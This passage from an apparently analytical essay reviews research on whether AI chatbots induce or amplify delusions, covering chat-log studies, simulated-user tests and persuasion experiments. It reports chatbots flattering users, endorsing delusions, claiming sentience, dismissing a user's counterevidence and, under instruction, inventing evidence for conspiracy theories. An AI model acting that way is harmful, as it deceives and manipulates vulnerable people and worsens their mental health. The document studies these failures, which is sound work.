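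Longer study periods provide more cases but make other explanations harder to rule out. Psychiatric News reports that 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study, we would expect about 16 after the release. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had become more likely to ask about them. The differences between versions may also not be very large. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a study in which all three versions of ChatGPT tested often responded badly to prompts from a simulated psychotic user, although GPT-5 did better than the free version.

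Only the companies can run the most informative experiment. They often test a new version on a random sample of users before releasing it to everyone. If OpenAI gave two versions to 8 million people each, about 5,600 people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, by its own estimate. A difference of 5% between the groups, or 280 people, would be unlikely to arise by chance. Random assignment would balance the groups for diagnoses, lost sleep and every other predisposition, including those nobody measured.

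Such a result would show how much difference the chatbot's behaviour made, but not whether it had amplified beliefs or induced them. A more sycophantic version might add cases only among people already close to psychosis. To find out, researchers would need to know what the affected users believed before the test. Many users have years of earlier conversations in their accounts, and with their permission, researchers could check whether a belief had already come up in those conversations.

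## Who influences whom in the chat logs

A chatbot may make claims that the user comes to accept, or it may agree with what the user already thought. Chat logs are the best evidence of which happened because they keep the messages in order. Even a complete record of the user's health and beliefs before they used a chatbot wouldn't show what happened in the conversation.

### 19 users and 391,562 messages

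*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some of the others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The median conversation has 14 messages, but the longest has 5,067. Two people's logs make up 48% of the messages, so the researchers calculate most rates for each person and average them.

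After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes for things a message might do, such as endorse a delusion or claim that the chatbot is sentient. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about self-harm and violence, and a few others, required at least a 9.

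To check Gemini's coding, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, with three people rating each one. Gemini agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The humans' kappa with one another was not much higher, at 0.613. But Gemini's errors were mostly matches that the human majority didn't find. In the half of the sample that the researchers drew at random, Gemini found 49 matches and the human majority found 25, so many of the study's percentages are probably too high.

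### What the chatbots wrote

The paper reports in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. The most common form of sycophancy was praise or encouragement, which appeared in 65% of chatbot messages. Gemini coded 37.5% of chatbot messages as attaching grand significance to the user or the conversation. In one of these, the chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes worth billions. Gemini coded 21.2% of chatbot messages as claiming or implying that the chatbot was sentient.

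The figure for sentience is far more reliable than the one for grand significance. In the check, a majority of the human raters confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that Gemini had flagged for claims of sentience (kappa 0.89), but only 4 of the 13 it had flagged for grand significance (kappa 0.24). If Gemini was wrong that often throughout the logs, the true rate of grand significance is closer to 12%. The human raters also agreed little with one another about grand significance, so the code may be too vague to measure well.

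Some sequences in the logs suggest that the chatbot was following the user's lead. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Romantic messages from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have written more romantic messages and more messages overall.

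### Who raised each delusion first

None of the 28 codes records who first raised a delusion, and no other study seems to have coded this. The clinicians who rated the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* noted whether the chatbot validated a belief, but not who introduced it.

Searching the coded logs for the first delusional message wouldn't settle the question. Any message coded as delusional before the delusion begins is miscoded, and in a log with thousands of early messages, the first match would often be one of these. Someone would have to read each log from the beginning, but some logs don't include the person's earliest conversations.

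Moore and colleagues' short summaries of the 19 logs contain hints of influence in both directions. The chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics led one person to believe they could see into the future. Another asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot produced a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the user helped to develop. A third offered articles and friends' accounts as counterevidence in a discussion of AI sentience, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the person that they were in danger for having discovered something suppressed. In other logs the user supplied the material. One gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness, and another created a new form of mysticism while writing stories. Most of the summaries don't make clear whether the user or the chatbot introduced the delusional ideas.

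Former believers also describe both kinds of influence. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people from an online community for those who have been through such spirals. One described the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity", which sounds like induction. The interviews also include the remark that it "plays on the thing that you strive most", which implies that the striving was already there. The interviewees were recalling long exchanges after concluding that the chatbot had misled them, so their accounts are weak evidence about who said what first.

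### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, an April 2026 follow-up by many of the same researchers, examines whether, when one side endorses a delusion, the other becomes more likely to do so in the messages that follow. This question is narrower, and the logs are better suited to answering it. The study uses nearly the same data, 390,447 messages from 19 people, and labels each message yes or no for whether it expresses apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypotheticals don't count.

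The model has four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages. It works as follows:

1. Each path has a running total, which starts at zero in every conversation. The total rises by one whenever the speaker at the start of the path endorses a delusion.
2. Before each message from the speaker at the other end, the total shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ). The number λ is the path's decay rate, so a high λ means that influence fades quickly.
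3. Multiplying the total by the path's strength, β, gives the amount that the path adds to the log-odds that the message will endorse a delusion.
4. For a user's message, the model adds the contributions of the chatbot's earlier messages and the user's own to a baseline for that user. It does the same for the chatbot's messages.

The researchers then looked for the strengths, decay rates and baselines that made the real sequence of messages most probable. They let strengths and baselines differ from person to person but used the same decay rates for everyone.

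| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds for the next | Average influence in log-odds | Average influence on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 | × 1.5 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 | × 3.0 |

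Before any decay, the user's influence is more than four times as strong as the chatbot's (5.68 against 1.25). Each influence decays once before it reaches the next message, and the user's decays faster. After that decay, a delusional message from the user multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5, and one from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by about 1.7. With typical baselines and no other recent delusional messages, the chance would rise from 7% to 21% for the chatbot's reply and from 5% to 8% for the user's next message.

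### Removing the chatbot's effect on the user

To test whether chatbots influence users, the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model. If chatbots only echoed delusions that were developing independently, the smaller model should have predicted users' messages about as well as the full one.

It did clearly worse. The chi-square statistic, the standard measure of the difference, was 2988.49. The full model has three extra parameters (3 degrees of freedom): the path's average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its decay rate. If those parameters were useless, the statistic would exceed about 16 only once in 1,000 times.

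The statistic is so large partly because it is computed from about 181,000 user messages. On average, the improvement makes each message less than 1% more probable. A chatbot's recent messages therefore help predict what the user will write next, but only slightly once the model accounts for the user's own recent messages.

### Users trigger rises and chatbots keep them going

The table's last two columns show the average influence that had built up by the time each message was written. The chatbot's earlier messages raised the odds of a delusional user message by about 1.5 times, and so did the user's own earlier messages. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest, at about 3 times, and lasted the longest. When it was high, it still tended to be high 17 chatbot messages later, whereas the user's influence on the chatbot stayed detectable for only four.

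The researchers conclude that users cause sharp, immediate rises in delusional talk and that chatbots keep it going. In these logs, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages mattered more than sycophancy, which most public discussion blames. If so, a chatbot needs to be able to retract a bad claim, and opening a new chat might help a user more than arguing in the old one.

Half of the chatbots' direct effect on users fades within a single turn. Chatbots had more influence on users, on average, than users had on chatbots (0.38 against 0.24), mainly because chatbots endorsed delusions in more messages (59,822 against 27,677). But with the model's average values, one delusional message from a user adds about 1.6 to the chatbot's log-odds of expressing a delusion, summed over all later turns, while one from a chatbot adds about 0.9 to the user's.

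This result partly supports both views. The sharp rises come from users, as the amplification view would predict. But the chatbots tended to continue with the subject after users dropped it, which they wouldn't have done if they merely reflected their users. They kept returning to odd ideas that might otherwise have faded within days. If that prolonged a user's belief, the chatbot had persuasive power, even if the idea was the user's own.

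A sharp rise in delusional talk is also different from its first appearance. The model's running totals reset to zero at the start of each conversation, so it can show how delusional talk rises and falls within a chat, but not where a belief that lasted for months came from.

The chatbot's influence also seems to have varied a lot between people. Under the model's assumption that its strength is normally distributed, the influence on the middle 95% of similar users would range from almost none to about twice the average. This estimate is rough because it comes from 19 people, but it fits the idea that some users are much easier to influence than others.

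### Temporal order and cause

The test for the chatbot's effect uses an idea that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One series of events *Granger-causes* another if knowing the first series' past lets us predict the second's future better than we could from the second's past alone. This is evidence of causation because causes come before their effects, but something else can produce the same pattern.

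Suppose a user asks why they keep seeing the number 11. The coding doesn't mark this message as delusional because it is only a question. The chatbot responds to the suspicion implied by the question, saying that the number is a message, and the user's next message agrees. The chatbot's reply predicted the user's belief, but the user may have held that belief before asking. Coding errors add to the problem. When people checked the labels, about a third of the user messages marked as delusional were not, and the coding had missed a fifth of the delusional messages.

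The chatbot may influence itself less than it appears to, for a similar reason. If a user spends 50 messages asking practical questions about an impossible invention, the chatbot may endorse it in nearly every reply while the user never quite does. This would appear in the model as the chatbot influencing itself, even though the user was choosing the subject.

The study measures how often users express delusions, not how strongly they believe them. As with the manifestos on Reddit, a user may endorse a belief without holding it. Some of these conversations appear to have begun as role play or fiction and only gradually become sincere. A user can also be completely convinced of a delusion and spend a week writing about something else.

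Finally, the sample contains only people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion. If these people were unusually easy to influence, the chatbot's effect on an ordinary user would be smaller. Random assignment would give better evidence of cause, but trying to make people deluded would be unethical.

### Scripted and simulated users

Researchers can avoid the ethical problem by replacing the user with a script or another language model. If chatbots merely followed their users, different chatbots should respond similarly to the same messages.

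In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day. The messages come from an isolated, sleep-deprived man who moves from mild odd experiences towards psychosis and grows suspicious of technology. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated his state as a possible mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 first did so on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, GPT-4o on day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 never did.

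Models that recognised the problem didn't always advise the man to spend less time with the chatbot. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues call Haiku's response premature. Each model had only one conversation, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Because the script never changes, the test can't show whether any of these replies would have helped the man.

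*LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested chatbots in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracies, grand ideas or fringe science, and could respond to what the chatbot said. In the ordinary ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

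The same model could behave differently depending on how and when it was tested. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the connection that software developers use, as it did in the app. In an August 2025 test, the API version of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. By October, with the same starting prompts, the ratio had reversed. Most automated tests use the API, so their results may not match the behaviour of the chatbot that people talked to.

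Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, built simulated users from real people's Reddit posting histories. The people in one group had each posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling unreal. A matched comparison group had posted about subjects like cooking and engineering. Each simulated user talked to GPT-5 and two small open models for 34 turns, while a classifier scored how delusional the user's language was, from 0 to 1. The score rose by about 0.02 a turn in the first group and fell slightly in the comparison group.

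This is weaker evidence for the amplification view than it first appears. Only users with a history of such language got worse, but the comparison group's conversations started from ordinary posts about ordinary subjects. Nobody tested what happens when someone with no such history asks an idle question about the nature of numbers, as Allan Brooks did. The classifier was also trained on posts from the same two kinds of community, so it may partly detect the topic. Writing about feeling unreal isn't a delusion, and people who feel that way often know the feeling is false.

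The study's other experiment gives better evidence about cause because it changed only the chatbot. When Shimgekar and colleagues gave the chatbot the user's current score before each reply, its answers became more cautious and the first group's scores fell instead of rising. In this simulation, at least, the chatbot's replies determined whether users' scores rose or fell. But the users were language models, as in Dohnány and colleagues' simulation, so it is again unclear how far real people would follow the chatbot.

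### Newer models in the original conversations

Researchers can also keep the real user's messages and replace only the chatbot. In *DelusionEval* (August 2026), Moore and colleagues had other models continue excerpts from 18 of these logs, and GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 behaviours. Four of these concern delusions, such as endorsing one or claiming to be sentient. The original chatbots had shown these four behaviours in 86.2% of the replies judged for them.

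All the new replies had a lower rate, but much of the drop did not come from better models. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and when the researchers ran it again, its rate was 50.3%. They had picked the excerpts because the original replies were so bad, so a second attempt would usually be better. The rerun also lacked the ChatGPT app's memory and hidden instructions. It is therefore better to compare a newer model's score with 50% than with 86%.

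By that standard, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is a large improvement at 15.6%, and its smaller version is better still at 11.2%. Other companies' models varied widely. Grok 4.20 with reasoning off was at about 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 64.1%. Newer or larger models weren't always better. GPT-4 Turbo, older than GPT-4o, was at 32.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced romantic or bonding messages about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%).

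The reasoning text from one model, Qwen3.5, suggests how a chatbot can keep a delusion going without any change in the user. The text frequently described the conversation as role play or creative writing, which made staying in character look acceptable. In one case, the reasoning was that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

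These differences show that the user's messages don't fully determine what a chatbot says, so the original chatbots were doing more than following their users. They don't show how much the users' beliefs depended on the chatbots' replies. The researchers scored each new reply and then returned to the original transcript for the next one, so no user responded to GPT-5.4.

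## Does amplifying a belief take less persuasive power than creating one?

Even if the user raised the delusion first in every chat log, that wouldn't show that chatbots are weak persuaders. Someone who already half believes a claim seems to need a smaller change in belief, but the size of that change depends on how we measure belief, and three common measures give different results.

Suppose 100 people each talk to a chatbot about an idea of their own. At the start, 20 of them are 60% sure that their idea is a great discovery, and the other 80 think theirs almost certainly isn't. By the end, the 20 are 99% sure and the 80 haven't changed their minds.

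On a scale from 0 to 100, each of the 20 has moved 39 points, and the average across all 100 people is 7.8. The *persuasion rate* is the share of people not already convinced whom a message converts. If "convinced" means thinking the claim more likely true than false, the rate is zero, because the 20 were already convinced at the start and none of the other 80 is convinced now. In log-odds, each of the 20 has moved by about 4.2, which takes evidence 66 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If people act on such a belief only when they are at least 95% sure, 20 people will now act on it, up from none.

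| Change in belief | Points | Log-odds | Becomes a convert (passes 50%) | Passes a 95% threshold for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 40% | 39 | 4.2 | No | No |
| 1% to 50% | 49 | 4.6 | No | No |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| 50% to 99% | 49 | 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 60% to 99% | 39 | 4.2 | No | Yes |

The persuasion rate includes a rise from 45% to 55% but excludes one from 60% to 99%, even though the second is ten times as large in log-odds. Measuring change in percentage points includes both rises but understates changes near the ends of the scale.

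In log-odds, going from 1% to 50% is as large a change as going from 50% to 99%, so a chatbot that makes a firm disbeliever undecided has influenced them as strongly as one that makes an undecided person almost certain. The same change that takes someone from 60% to 99% would take someone at 1% only to 40%. If the other 80 people had started at 1% and the chatbot had influenced them as strongly as the 20, the persuasion rate would therefore still be zero.

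### The persuasion rate

Economists use the persuasion rate to compare messages that reach different numbers of people. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, applied it to Fox News, a conservative television channel that cable companies added in some American towns but not others between 1996 and 2000. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got the channel than in towns that didn't.

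That effect is small partly because the channel's arrival added only a small share of the population to its audience, and many of those viewers would have voted Republican anyway. Allowing for both, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The estimate rises to between 11% and 28% if only people who watched for at least half an hour at a time count as viewers.

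DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give the general formula:

f = 100 × (y₁ − y₀) ÷ ((e₁ − e₀) × (1 − b))

Here y₁ and y₀ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, e₁ and e₀ are the shares who receive the message, and b is the share who would do it without any message. In their example, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. Only 10% of the treatment group got a letter, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, so the letters could change the behaviour of only 2% of the group. They changed it for half of those people, a persuasion rate of 50%.

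Dividing by 1 − b leaves out everyone who is already convinced. This makes sense for an election, where a strong supporter's vote counts no more than a weak supporter's. DellaVigna and Kaplan acknowledge that they didn't study how strongly existing Republicans held their convictions. That strength matters much more for delusions. Someone who is 60% sure they have broken the world's encryption might look for a mathematician to check it, while someone who is 99% sure might write to the National Security Agency, as Allan Brooks did.

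The persuasion rate also depends on what counts as being convinced. If it means leaning towards the belief, the rate for the 20 people who went from 60% to 99% is zero, because they already leaned that way. If it means being at least 95% sure, the rate is 20%, because nobody was that sure beforehand and 20 of the 100 are now. Similarly, part of Fox News's effect seems to have come from conservatives in Democratic-leaning districts who would not otherwise have voted. They count as converts because they voted, though their opinions may hardly have changed.

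The measures can also give conflicting results on real data. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which a women's clothing company sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12 over eight months. Among people who had rarely bought from the company, the extra catalogues raised the share who bought something from 33.9% to 36.7%. Among frequent customers, the share rose from 66.8% to 69.1%. The effect was larger for the occasional customers in percentage points (2.8 against 2.3) and slightly larger in log-odds. But the persuasion rate was higher for the frequent customers, at 6.9% against 4.2%, because fewer of them were left to persuade. People could therefore cite this experiment for or against the claim that persuasion works best on those who are already keen.

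### Undecided people and conspiracy theories

The delusion cases don't include before-and-after measurements of belief, but experiments can. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults in total. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each to a chatbot instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. In all but the third study, the instructions also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the median conversation took five to ten minutes, depending on the study.

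| Study and chatbot | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. But in the first study, 16% of people in the debunking group changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the theory.

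The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. Right after the conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Because the correction came immediately, we don't know how long the belief would have lasted without it. It also came from researchers who admitted the deception, whereas Brooks had to find a second opinion himself.

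Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by about two thirds. In roughly 15% of these conversations, it didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it, which lowered belief by 14 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It could do this by choosing true but misleading facts, much like the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model that could select evidence but not invent it. When OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 was told to promote a conspiracy theory, without the accuracy instruction, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

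These experiments test a mixture of induction and amplification. Each participant chose a theory they already found partly credible, and had to give reasons for both believing and doubting it. A 14-point rise moves someone who starts at 30 towards a claim they leaned against, but makes someone who starts at 70 surer of a claim they already favoured. The average starting point in the first study was 55, so the result doesn't describe either person very well.

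The effect also varied a lot between people. Costello and colleagues estimated the gap between how someone would rate a theory after hearing the case for it and after hearing the case against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and frequent users were harder to persuade. Politics, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. So trust in the chatbot was the predisposition that mattered most here, and it isn't a psychiatric vulnerability.

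### What the same conversation might do to a disbeliever

Costello and colleagues did not test anyone who began by thinking the theory was nonsense, and extrapolating to such a person gives different results depending on how we measure the shift. In the first study, a participant who started at the average of 55 and moved by the average amount, 13.6 points, ended at 68.6. That is a shift of about 0.58 in log-odds. Someone who started at 1% would end at only about 1.8% if the shift were constant in log-odds, but at 14.6% if it were constant in points.

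There is some evidence that persuasive information moves everyone in the same direction by about the same number of points, as Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel*. Across 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016) found no group that moved away from the evidence, whatever its members had thought beforehand.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, also tested whether the effect depended on how strongly people believed at the start. They recruited people who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, within days of each event. A chatbot that argued against these beliefs lowered them by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. In the Trump experiment, the effect didn't depend significantly on initial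 belief, and in the Kirk experiment it was larger for people who started higher. If the effect were constant in log-odds instead, a conversation that lowered a belief from 60% to 52.5% would lower one of 90% by only about 3 points.

So 1.8% may be too low an estimate of a real disbeliever's rating. However, both experiments tested believers, and the same 13.6-point rise would be surprising in someone who starts at 1%. It would be a log-odds shift of 2.8, almost five times the shift in undecided people. Either way, the disbeliever would still think the theory is probably false after one short conversation.

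Newer models would do somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people by 23.2 points, which is about 1.0 in log-odds for someone who starts at 50%. The same log-odds shift would take someone from 1% to about 2.7%.

Long conversations might persuade people much more, but amplifying a belief would still take nearly as much persuasion as creating one. If each chat added 0.58 and nothing faded, it would take about eight chats to bring someone from 1% to 50% and about seven from 60% to 99%. The effects probably wouldn't add up so neatly, since a second conversation would repeat many of the arguments from the first.

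All of this treats slider ratings as probabilities, but people's ratings aren't calibrated. If they were, about half of the theories rated at 50% would be true. In Costello and colleagues' first study, participants rated their theories at about 55 on average, but an automated fact-check across the studies classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

One participant began at 49% on the theory that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft, went to 99% after talking to GPT-4o, and fell to 10% after the correction. It seems more likely that the participant used 99% to mean something like "yes, I'm convinced" than to give a precise probability. Taken literally, the ratings would imply that the conversation moved this person about as far in log-odds as going from 1% to 50%, and that the correction then supplied evidence nearly 900 times as likely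 if the theory was false as if it was true. Rounding up like this distorts changes in log-odds much more than changes in percentage points.

### Belief and willingness to post

In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theory reduced the share of people who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. The share rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was quite statistically significant, and there was no significant change with Gemini.

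A threshold for action could explain part of this. Someone whose belief rises from 50% to 73% is still far from sure and may not want to vouch for the theory in public, while a little extra doubt might be enough to stop someone from posting. But a threshold can't explain all of it, because the difference was just as large among people whose beliefs hadn't moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when a post might be false because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. In any case, a 20-point change in belief predicted poorly what people said they would do.

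### Experiments on sycophantic chatbots

The chatbots in the delusion cases had no instructions to argue for anything. Experiments on sycophancy are closer to those cases, and they mostly test amplification because the chatbot supports a view the person already holds. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. They found that a chatbot's agreement made people overconfident and their political attitudes more extreme. The persuasion rate would not capture this effect, because someone who goes from mild to strong support for a policy hasn't changed sides.

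The sycophantic chatbots also increased people's sense that they were better than average, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. That is a small step in the direction Brooks went, though thinking yourself a bit cleverer than most people is common and very far from a delusion. Rathje and colleagues warn that people prefer sycophantic chatbots and don't notice the sycophancy. If so, ordinary users might choose the chatbots that amplify their views the most.

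*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments about personal disputes, with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people read a scenario and then a reply that either endorsed the user's behaviour or didn't. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who got sycophantic replies were about 62% more convinced that they were in the right with the scenarios, and about 25% more convinced in the live chats. These are relative differences between average ratings, so we can't convert them into log-odds or a persuasion rate.

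A later version of the paper reports that even a single sycophantic conversation also made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. Most people who have fallen out with someone probably think they were at least partly in the right, so the chatbot only had to agree with them to change what they intended to do.

People who have no view at all are harder to test. The closest experiment is in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), where participants tried to work out an arbitrary hidden rule behind sequences of numbers, so nobody arrived with a long-held opinion about it. Over three rounds with an ordinary GPT model, the 105 people in one group became 5.4 points more confident in their answers on average. The model had no instructions to flatter them, but it behaved no differently from one told to give examples confirming the user's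 guess. Another group was shown random sequences that fitted the true rule, so they saw numbers that contradicted their expectations.

Even this study doesn't cleanly test induction, because the participants formed their own guesses before the chatbot supported them. The chatbot was amplifying beliefs that were a few minutes old. The effect was also small and uneven. The standard deviation of the change was 22.7 points, more than four times the average, so a large minority of people probably became less confident. But the result does suggest that a chatbot can strengthen a belief in people with no long-standing predisposition to it.

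### Reinforcement and the "limited effects" of mass media

Researchers had a similar argument about newspapers and radio in the mid-twentieth century. Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, concluded that the media "are more likely to reinforce than to change". A study of Erie County voters during the 1940 American presidential campaign had found reinforcement about ten times as common as conversion, and a study of the 1948 campaign in Elmira found a ratio of nine to one.

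Klapper expanded the argument in his 1960 book, *The Effects of Mass Communication*. Papacharissi, in *Uses and Gratifications*, summarises the book as concluding that the media's effects are minor, though it allowed for indirect and long-term ones. According to the sociologist Elihu Katz, the book codified the field, and "limited effects" was still the dominant model 25 years after the last of the voting studies.

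The ten-to-one ratio is weaker evidence for limited effects than it appears, because Klapper describes the larger category as "reinforcement, or constancy of opinion". That category would include both a voter whose mild preference became passionate and a voter who ignored the whole campaign. The ratio shows that few people changed sides, which is also what the persuasion rate measures, but it doesn't show how much surer the others became.

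Klapper attributed the lack of conversion mostly to the audience. People choose messages they expect to agree with and remember them selectively. They also belong to groups of like-minded friends, who discourage them from changing their minds. He thought the media could change opinions directly when these forces were absent, and were "quite effective" at forming opinions on new issues. If he was right, someone talking alone to a chatbot about a question they have never considered has unusually little protection from persuasion. They still choose the subject, but they have no settled opinion to defend and nobody else in the conversation to disagree.

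One of Klapper's examples resembles the dispute about chatbots. In a survey of about 700 regular listeners to classical music on the radio, 53% said that radio had either started their interest in the music or developed a mild interest that they had rarely pursued. Klapper called radio an "energizing agent" for tendencies with other causes, since many of the new listeners hoped that the music would raise their social standing or had friends who urged them to listen. He may be right, but some of them might never have become regular listeners without radio, and for them it made a large difference even though it worked on an existing tendency.

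Some later scholars argued that reinforcement is an effect in its own right. In a debate about whether the media still persuade people who choose their own news, Holbert, Garrett and Gleason pointed out that theories of persuasion had always included reinforcement. Bennett and Iyengar replied in *The Shifting Foundations of Political Communication* that most social scientists consider it less consequential than forming or changing an attitude. Their better objection was that a reinforcement effect requires exposure the audience didn't choose. If people with strong views seek out programmes that agree with them, their views may explain what they watch rather than the other way round.

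This objection applies to most of the evidence about chatbot-associated delusions. Users choose how long to talk and what to talk about, and a sycophantic chatbot's replies depend on opinions they have already expressed. But the objection doesn't apply to the experiments on sycophancy in personal disputes, because the researchers chose at random who got agreeable replies. So reinforcement by a chatbot is a real effect, at least in short conversations.

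### Easy inductions and hard amplifications

Creating a belief can be very easy. If a tourist asks a stranger when the museum closes and the stranger says five o'clock, the tourist's confidence in that answer might rise from 10% to 95%. This is a bigger change in log-odds than going from 60% to 99%, but it takes little persuasive power because the tourist had no reason to doubt the answer and no earlier opinion to give up.

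So evidence that a chatbot induced a belief doesn't show that the chatbot is good at persuasion. Brooks trusted ChatGPT and couldn't check its mathematics, so he was in some ways like the tourist. We can't infer much from his case about whether the chatbot could convince a mathematician, or anyone else with good reasons to disagree.

Amplification can also be easy. Raising someone's confidence in a belief from 95% to 99% is a shift of about 1.7 in log-odds, while raising it from 55% to 99% is a shift of 4.4. Clinicians might describe both as worsening an existing belief. To judge how much the chatbot did, we would need to know how confident the person was before and after, and we rarely know either.

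There are still two good reasons to be more cautious about inferring persuasive power from amplification. One is that the belief might have grown anyway. Without a chatbot, someone who has thought an idea absurd for 20 years would probably have gone on thinking so, whereas someone in the early stages of psychosis might still have gone from 60% to 99% sure of a belief. That makes the chatbot's contribution harder to measure, but not necessarily small.

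The other reason is that a disbeliever may respond less to the same words. People who want something to be true may give more weight to a reply that supports it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow similarly say that the persuasion rate will vary with the audience's earlier beliefs and shouldn't be treated as a constant. A shift of 4.2 in someone who was already hopeful therefore doesn't show that the chatbot could produce the same shift in someone who wasn't.

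Sceptics are right that amplification alone is poor evidence that a chatbot could convince people who firmly disagree with it. But this doesn't show that its effects are weak on people already inclined to agree with it, and earlier surveys suggest that this group is not small.

An amplifying chatbot may sometimes affect what a person does without changing the belief much. The man whom Shah and Morrin describe was already convinced that his brain had been perfected when he reached hospital, so his score on any measure of belief could not have risen much. But when doctors in the emergency department prescribed an antipsychotic, he refused it and said that the chatbot's advice had influenced his decision. He agreed to take the drug once he was on a ward. He later wrote that he had come to see AI as a trustworthy source after using it reliably for several years, and that during the episode he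 had started to ignore his family, friends and doctors.

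## Recruitment by an AI that can only amplify

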